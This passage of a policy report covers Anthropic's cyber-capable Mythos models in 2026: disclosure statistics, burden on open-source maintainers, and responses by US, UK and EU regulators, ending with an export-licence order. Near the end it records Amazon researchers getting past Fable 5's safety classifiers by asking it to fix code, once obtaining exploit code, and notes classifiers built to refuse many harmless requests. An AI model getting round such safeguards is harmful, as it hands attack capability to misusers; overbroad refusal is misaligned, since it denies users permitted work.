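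The 57% drop is small in absolute terms. Most of these researchers report a flaw only occasionally, so for those who had mainly worked on the partners' code, it amounts to each reporting one fewer flaw every two years. Part of the drop may continue a decline that had started in 2025. Outside reports to the partners roughly tripled overall because many people without a credit in 2024 began sending them, perhaps with help from publicly available AI models. The partners therefore didn't run short of outside help, even though some of their established contributors moved elsewhere.

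The move may have helped software that Glasswing did not cover. If a researcher stops searching Microsoft's code because Microsoft's own staff find the flaws first, a smaller company may receive the researcher's next report.

### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it as well as customers, so doubling the number of published flaws could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck maintains one, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the other. (CISA defends networks and is separate from CAISI, which tests AI models.)

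Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or almost two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws fell much less, because the partners were publishing more than twice as many flaws. Suppose they published 1,000 flaws before the launch and attackers exploited 14 of them within a month. After the launch, the partners would publish about 2,200 flaws in the same time, and attackers would exploit 0.5% of them, or 11.

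Of the partners' flaws published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Mosk attributes the lower share of exploited flaws to the partners having published many additional flaws that attackers weren't using. He calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

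The evidence for a lower share also depends on the comparison. The decline is statistically significant over one month but not three when measured against the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when measured against the 26 other firms. Exploitation is rare, and observers notice attacks on Chinese products late, a median of 175 days after the flaw becomes public. Over the main study period, Mosk's data included only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the partners' products.

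Glasswing's greatest possible benefit would be to remove flaws before attackers discovered them, which should reduce the number of zero-day attacks on the partners' products. That number hadn't changed significantly by the autumn, but six months is a short time in which to see a drop. The partners have only about four such attacks a month, and attackers had probably prepared many of them before the launch. The study therefore suggests that the extra disclosures did no great harm, but it can't yet show that they prevented attacks.

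### Doubts about the comparison

The partners received free credits as well as Mythos, so part of the increase may reflect extra spending on the search, as Epoch AI had suggested. Chinese firms were also cut off from other American models. When Mosk allowed for the partners' access to Opus 4.6 from February, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%, with a plausible range from 3% to 158%. He made no similar adjustment for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks after the launch. The headline result is best read as the combined effect of Mythos, the credits and perhaps some other American tools.

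The partners Anthropic picked were large American companies whose software many others depend on and whose security teams can act on a report. A small company might get much less from the same model. Mosk's method controls for permanent differences between firms, but it can't measure how much Mythos would help a firm unlike these partners.

China's disclosure rules could also skew the comparison. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the partners look better. Mosk found that they rose instead, from 157 to 193 a month, but he can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of public databases. The Chinese firms also publish far fewer flaws than the partners, averaging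 less than one a month each. When he kept only the 27 best-known firms, the effect dropped to about 90%.

Comparing the partners with the 26 firms from other countries avoids the problem of Chinese rules, and relative to those firms the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%. However, this comparison ends in May, before most of the increase. The comparison group was also contaminated, because at least one of the 26 firms, Cloudflare, already had Mythos and had found 2,000 bugs with it. According to Mosk's list, Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May. A company that runs its own services can often repair them without telling the public, so published flaws are an incomplete measure of what people found.

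Mosk's single-author paper, which appeared in November, remains the best evidence on whether the partners would have found these flaws anyway. It makes a sizeable effect on published flaws likely. Most of his sources are public, so other researchers can try to reproduce the work, and they should do so before anyone relies on the exact percentages. Mosk has no data on whether people installed the fixes, so he can't say whether the software they run became safer.

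### The work that fell to maintainers

Open-source maintainers were already receiving too many reports before Mythos arrived. On 17 March, three weeks before the launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others because AI had led to an unprecedented number of reports to maintainers. The foundation, a launch partner, warned in *Introducing Project Glasswing* of "a tidal wave of AI-generated zero-day vulnerabilities" and presented the programme as part of the answer.

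Glasswing also added to the flood of reports that some maintainers had to handle. Anthropic acknowledged in May that several had said they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down so they had time to write patches. Sending fewer reports would give them that time, but it would also leave them unaware of real flaws in their software for longer.

When reports skip the outside check, the work of checking them falls to maintainers, who have the least time for it. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes sent such reports at the maintainers' request. By November, it gave these requests as only one of its reasons, and reports without an outside check made up 63% of the total. Some maintainers may prefer an early, unchecked warning, but others will spend hours on reports that turn out to need no fix.

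Garrity recounts that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to estimate an error rate, but somebody had to investigate all of them to identify the vulnerability.

In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared team for handling serious flaws in important open-source software. *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a single channel through which maintainers can deal with reports of these flaws. This should help when several companies scan the same program and report the same flaw. Where an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites will produce the fixes itself. The Linux Foundation lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among Akrites'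 founding backers. Of all the responses to the maintainers' problem, Akrites comes closest to supplying the people they need to do the repairs.

### Which patches to install first

In June 2026, CISA issued a directive on patching by risk, which means first fixing the flaws that attackers are using or will probably use soon, and letting less dangerous ones wait. CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies. A private hospital that runs Ledgerline doesn't have to follow them, but it can consult the same public catalogue of exploited flaws.

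Mosk's figures show why the order of patching matters. By late October, attackers had exploited only 2.4% of the flaws that appeared in partners' products between January 2024 and March 2026. An agency that patched everything in order of arrival would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was attacking. Attacks on 57% of the exploited flaws had begun by the day of publication, so an agency could have patched those first, but it would have had to guess which other flaws attackers would exploit later.

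Predicting which flaws attackers will use may have become harder. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free public service, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. It rated the partners' newer flaws about as likely to be used as their older ones, which implied that more would be used as disclosures multiplied, but the number stayed about the same. Early scores depend partly on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists, so they may overrate flaws that defenders found by scanning code and attackers never noticed.

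The directive can improve security only if agencies install the right patches in time. Inspectors would have to check the agencies' machines to find out whether they do, because the CVE catalogue and Anthropic's totals cover flaws only up to the software maker's fix.

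## How bank supervisors, the UK and the EU responded to Mythos

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to warn them about the model. European supervisors followed with statements, letters and a deadline, and in August the EU gained new powers over AI developers. Most of the binding measures were based on laws that predated the model.

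### The meeting at the Treasury

Accounts of the meeting differ by a day. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) both place it on Tuesday 7 April, but the law blog Data Protection Report puts it on the day after the announcement.

Bessent and Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others, to a meeting at short notice. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Nobody seems to have reported a more specific request. Claims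 Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

Coverage of the announcement is very unlikely to have prompted a meeting on the same day, although the March leak had already put the model in the news. Anthropic had briefed US officials before the launch, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell inferred that the meeting resulted from those talks.

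Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", but Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for something the company already intended to do, though neither side seems to have published an agreement.

### What American bank regulators did next

On 17 April, ten days after the meeting, American regulators issued guidance on banks' use of models, but it did not address the danger that Bessent and Powell had described. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) sets out how banks should manage the risks of the models they use and replaces older guidance on tools such as credit scoring. American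 Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes a line that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance.

In May the OCC warned that AI was making attacks on banks faster, more sophisticated and easier to attempt, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). By October the three agencies were asking banks of all sizes whether they used Chinese-developed models, whether people still took part in key decisions and how they would shut down an autonomous system. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the agencies were "not yet being prescriptive" about what banks should do.

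On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers what a bank allows an AI system to do, who oversees the system and how the bank recovers if the system fails. The framework creates no new requirements. It concerns AI that banks use themselves, whereas the April warning was about attackers with a model like Mythos.

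When a House committee asked officials from four financial regulators about AI-powered attacks at a December hearing, they mostly described how they protected their own computers, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, added that the Fed worked closely with banks to find and patch flaws. In a new commitment that applies only to the regulators, the agencies also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if they discovered a serious breach of its confidential supervisory information, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach To Protect Highly Sensitive Information*.

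Eight months after the meeting, there was no sign of a new federal rule or mandatory test covering AI-assisted attacks on banks. However, regulators already required American banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures.

### The Bank of England and the IMF

On 22 April a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance said the UK financial sector was "prepared for these developments", according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. The Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury took a more urgent tone on 15 May in *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*. They wrote that the models' hacking abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. They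 told financial firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers' software and prepare to recover quickly from an attack.

The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* didn't mention the footnote and reported that firms "must" take active steps, where the authorities had written "should". CNA's *UK firms should take steps to limit risks from frontier AI models* presented the advice as meant for British companies in general rather than regulated financial firms. "Must" is a small exaggeration, since the Bank's existing rules already required firms to prepare for disruption, but readers could easily have thought that the regulators had just created a new duty.

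The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, continued to warn about AI, telling the G20 group of large economies on 31 August that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Besides hacking, he also feared a market correction because investments in AI were so concentrated, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*.

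The Bank of England relied on persuasion. By October, British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a separate set of systems that can take over if attackers compromise the main ones. These systems are expensive, and the authorities planned to work with the industry on them rather than require them. The Bank also runs an information-sharing forum, which has published advice, such as the Bank's *Frontier AI*, on building the software around a model so that banks can use it safely for defence.

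The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can advise governments but does not supervise banks, so its warnings did not oblige banks to act. At its spring meeting in April, regulators and policymakers issued a series of warnings about Mythos. On 7 May the IMF published a post titled "Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks", which European supervisors later cited. In October it warned against "complacency" in financial markets and urged policymakers to strengthen cybersecurity.

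### The European Central Bank's deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro zone, responded more firmly than any other bank supervisor. On 7 July Buch (2026), the chair of its supervisory board, asked the banks' chief executives for plans by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each plan had to set out measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Banks were to start with faster patching, closer monitoring and checks on suppliers, then replace outdated systems and improve their recovery from attacks. The ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire by five months to give them time for this work.

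The demand also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110 and reports that the ECB planned no penalties for those that failed to comply. But ECB supervisors were to discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress, and most banks would want to stay on good terms with their supervisors. Bailey called the ECB's warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach.

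Buch based the demand on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on financial firms' computer systems. She didn't name Mythos, and she wrote that the danger was not tied to any single tool. In June the ECB (2026) had told a member of the European Parliament that cyber resilience had been among its priorities since 2020. New models made this work more urgent.

They also acted before incident reports showed a wave of attacks. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* describes a June report in which relatively few of the major computer incidents at financial firms involved cybersecurity.

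On the same day as Buch's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning. The warning described coordinated attacks on payment systems and runs on institutions that people thought were less secure, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to draw up plans against AI attacks*. The ESRB promised to reassess the danger every quarter.

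Three weeks later the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, issued *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which encouraged firms to act but added no requirements. The ESAs also began adding AI risks to their method for examining important technology suppliers to the financial sector, and planned to continue this work through 2027. This change could outlast the news coverage of Mythos, because examiners will use the method regardless.

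The banks' deadline passed in October. By December the ECB did not seem to have published its comparison of the banks' plans, so outsiders couldn't tell how many were adequate, let alone whether the banks had carried them out.

### The UK's fast test and open letter

AISI published its test of Mythos within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the UK government sent business leaders an open letter describing the increased danger and recommending how to respond. Jimmy Farrell judged in a late April opinion article, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026), that few governments had ever reacted so quickly to a new AI model.

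He credited AISI's structure for part of this speed. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and a streamlined approval process lets it recruit faster. It had staff ready to run the test as soon as Anthropic provided the model.

But AISI depended on Anthropic to provide it. Farrell wrote that the British approach "relies entirely on the voluntary goodwill" of developers. AISI can test models, publish results and advise ministers, but it cannot force a developer to hand over a model, fix its safeguards or delay a release. When a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it had no legal power to require another test.

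The open letter was advice too, so a company could agree with it and still put off replacing its old computers. The government doesn't seem to have published figures on how many companies changed their practices because of it.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but there is no sign that Parliament had passed such a law by December 2026. The fast response in April therefore produced public evidence and advice but left AISI's powers unchanged.

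### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and stricter rules for the most capable of them. The Act presumes that a model falls under the stricter rules if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists "cyber offence" among the risks they must address. Farrell quotes an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

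Suppose a new model can find the missing check in Ledgerline, the fictional billing program. The AI Act requires the model's developer to look for such abilities and reduce the danger they create. The Act's rules for models don't require Ledgerline's maker to fix the program or a hospital to install the patch. Other EU laws cover the security of software products and essential services.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Anthropic announced Mythos between those dates. Farrell argued in April that the Act could apply even before a model's release if the developer planned to offer it in the EU. Even if he was right, the Commission had to wait almost four months before it could investigate or fine anyone.

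Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. Farrell wanted the most capable models to need approval, pointing out that EU law already requires advance checks for medicines and aircraft.

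The law had set the August date two years earlier, so these powers would have started on the same day without Mythos. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, but kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

The European Commission also published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July. techUK's *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as building on existing laws. One of the plan's goals is to understand advanced models and their risks before they reach the market. That would address the gap Farrell described, but a plan creates no new duty for developers.

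### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

In one set, on safety and security, the AI Office asked developers how they protected their models, whether independent outsiders had tested them and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

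Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. A developer that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. But a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* pointed out that the requests came only weeks after several hacking incidents at AI companies. Those incidents are a more plausible reason for the security questions than the Mythos announcement in April, though the Commission doesn't seem to have said why it asked them.

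Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked questions but did not seem to have announced any fine or order over a model's hacking abilities.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. In April, Farrell reported that its lead scientific adviser post was still vacant, though applications had opened in late 2024. Its technology specialists worked on one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. The EU had also set aside €9 million for outside evaluations of models, which could help if the office can't do enough testing itself.

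### Preparing for a model that few Europeans could use

In July, the ECB told euro zone banks to prepare for models like Mythos. None of the banks had access to Mythos because of restrictions on such models, CNA reported, even though Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries in June. JPMorganChase had been a Glasswing partner since the launch. Its European unit had to give the ECB the same kind of plan as its euro zone rivals, but the parent company could already use Mythos to search its own software.

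Khaleej Times reported in October that European banks and regulators were frustrated and feared American banks would also get to test future models first. Anthropic had a security reason for keeping the group small, since every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. But attackers can also target banks outside the group, and a euro zone bank could be attacked with a similar model before it had used one for defence.

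Banks without access to Mythos could still use publicly available models to find many flaws, and most of what the ECB asked for, such as an inventory of equipment and reliable backups, didn't require a frontier model. Restricted access had a more serious effect on public oversight, because regulators who can't run a model have to rely on its developer or a body like AISI to learn how dangerous it is. The AI Office's power to evaluate models may reduce this dependence, but it came too late for the debate in April.

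### The Five Eyes warning

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the agencies believed such models were only months away. They wanted whole organisations and society to respond, but their advice was not binding.

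The clearest sign that anyone took up the Five Eyes statement came from outside the alliance. Two weeks later, Buch sent euro zone banks a letter with a list of 13 references, which included that statement and the British authorities' statement of May. Bank staff who were writing a plan for the ECB now had a reason to read both. The list doesn't show that any bank changed its defences because of the two statements, and nobody seems to have measured whether other companies did.

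### Where the responses stood in December 2026

| Response | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent–Powell meeting, 7 April | None | No sign of a resulting federal rule or test |
| AISI testing | Voluntary for developers | No power to compel access |
| UK open letter, April | Advice | No sign of a law on frontier models; effect on companies unmeasured |
| Bank of England joint statement, 15 May | No new duties; existing rules apply | Supervisors still favour cooperation |
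| IMF warnings | Advice | Repeated in October |
| Five Eyes warning, June | Advice | Cited by the ECB; effect unmeasured |
| ECB request for plans, 7 July | Supervisory demand under DORA; no penalties planned | Deadline passed; no published comparison of plans known |
| AI Act powers over models, from 2 August | Binding, with fines | In force; first requests sent; no fine over hacking risks known |
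| OCC framework, 4 November | Guide for examiners; no new duties for banks | Published |

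## Voluntary testing and an export licence order in Washington, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their most capable models for hacking ability before release. This voluntary scheme was still in place in November. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under threat of criminal penalties, to obtain a licence before giving two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The licence order lasted 18 days.

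### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

The government was testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In May, CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI like those it had held with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that it could see what the models were capable of. It had completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, so alarm about Mythos can't have been the only reason for them.

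An early draft of the executive order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the signed order allows at most 30. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, linked the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

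The cut matters because companies now release models frequently. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. With a 90-day review, officials could still have been testing one model when its successor was ready, and even a 30-day review takes up more than half of the gap.

Tom's Hardware called the order a response to Mythos and other powerful models, though Trump did not mention any model in it. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with officials on the approach for ten weeks, or since about 21 April. Officials were therefore hearing from the company directly while the Mythos headlines were still appearing, so it is hard to say how much the headlines influenced them.

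### What a covered frontier model is

The order applies to any "covered frontier model", but the published text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't specify how capable such a model must be. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold. The NSA, an intelligence agency, then decides which models meet it, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

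President Biden's 2023 order used a public threshold based on computing power, so a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Trump's version tests hacking ability directly, which is a better guide to danger, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials could widen or narrow the scheme without telling the public. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train their models on published tests and get misleading scores.

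Suppose a new model finds the missing check in Ledgerline, the invented billing program, and writes an exploit for it. The developer can ask whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, then work with them to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, perhaps Ledgerline's maker and a few hospital groups. The developer can refuse at any point.

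The government's 30-day period with the model comes before the trusted partners receive it. Some reporters missed this, including Forlini (2026), who described the period as coming before public release in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before public release, the government could have it two months before the public did.

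The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause doesn't stop a department from requiring a licence under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to giving officials a say in who gets early access, because they could use that power against companies in dispute with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

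The order also covers defence. CISA was to issue directives on protecting civilian federal computers, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. Like Akrites, the clearinghouse could spare maintainers some duplicate reports, but the order provided no new money for it.

### A framework the public can't read

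On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was complete, but Forlini wrote that the companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*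 (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The companies may well have agreed informally, but outsiders can't check what they agreed to.

Under the order, the benchmarking process is classified but the framework isn't. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers complained that they didn't know who the trusted partners were or what the threshold was, which meant a start-up could train a covered model without realising it.

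CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-November MeriTalk, a government technology news site, still described the voluntary scheme as the government's approach, although some members of Congress wanted to make reviews mandatory.

Companies had begun sharing models with the government before the framework was ready. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials in June and, at their request, released it first to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI took part but said reviews of this kind were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It released the model generally on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

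Meanwhile, the public was learning less about the government's tests. CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of a Chinese model on 23 July, but by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped the closer tie would bring it more money.

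Testing could continue despite CAISI's troubles because the order gave the main role to the NSA. But the NSA's tests are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many models the government has tested under the scheme, or whether any developer has fixed or delayed a model because of the results.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use, and it relied on classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that a user who found a small gap in them would probably still get nothing dangerous. As a result, they also refused many harmless requests.

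In the weeks before the release, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak like the one AISI's testers had developed for GPT-5.5.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, in any country, and faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

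Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The headline of Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) described the model only as banned.

Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, though they had had only three days to grow dependent on it. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before.

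### What Amazon found

Accounts of the letter differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) said he gave no basis for the restrictions. He seems to have stated the risk that the law required him to find but given no evidence for it.

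The concern came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The 12 June statement had not mentioned this result, which is more serious than finding known flaws.

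Anthropic then tried the exploit task on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that result is correct, the bypass gave foreign spies nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in that result, but other researchers with Amazon's report could easily repeat it, because anyone can use most of the models.

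The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because a user who got past the classifiers once might have found a way to unlock something worse. Administration officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, but a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The government had published neither its evidence nor the letter, so outsiders could not judge whose account was more accurate.

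### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other comes from a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

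Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends these letters privately to chip companies about particular customers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

It is also unclear whether using Claude counts as an export. Customers send requests over the internet to a computer running the model and receive its answers, not a copy of the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that this kind of remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it didn't have that power yet. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out these problems in *Commerce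 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

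### The security leaders' letter

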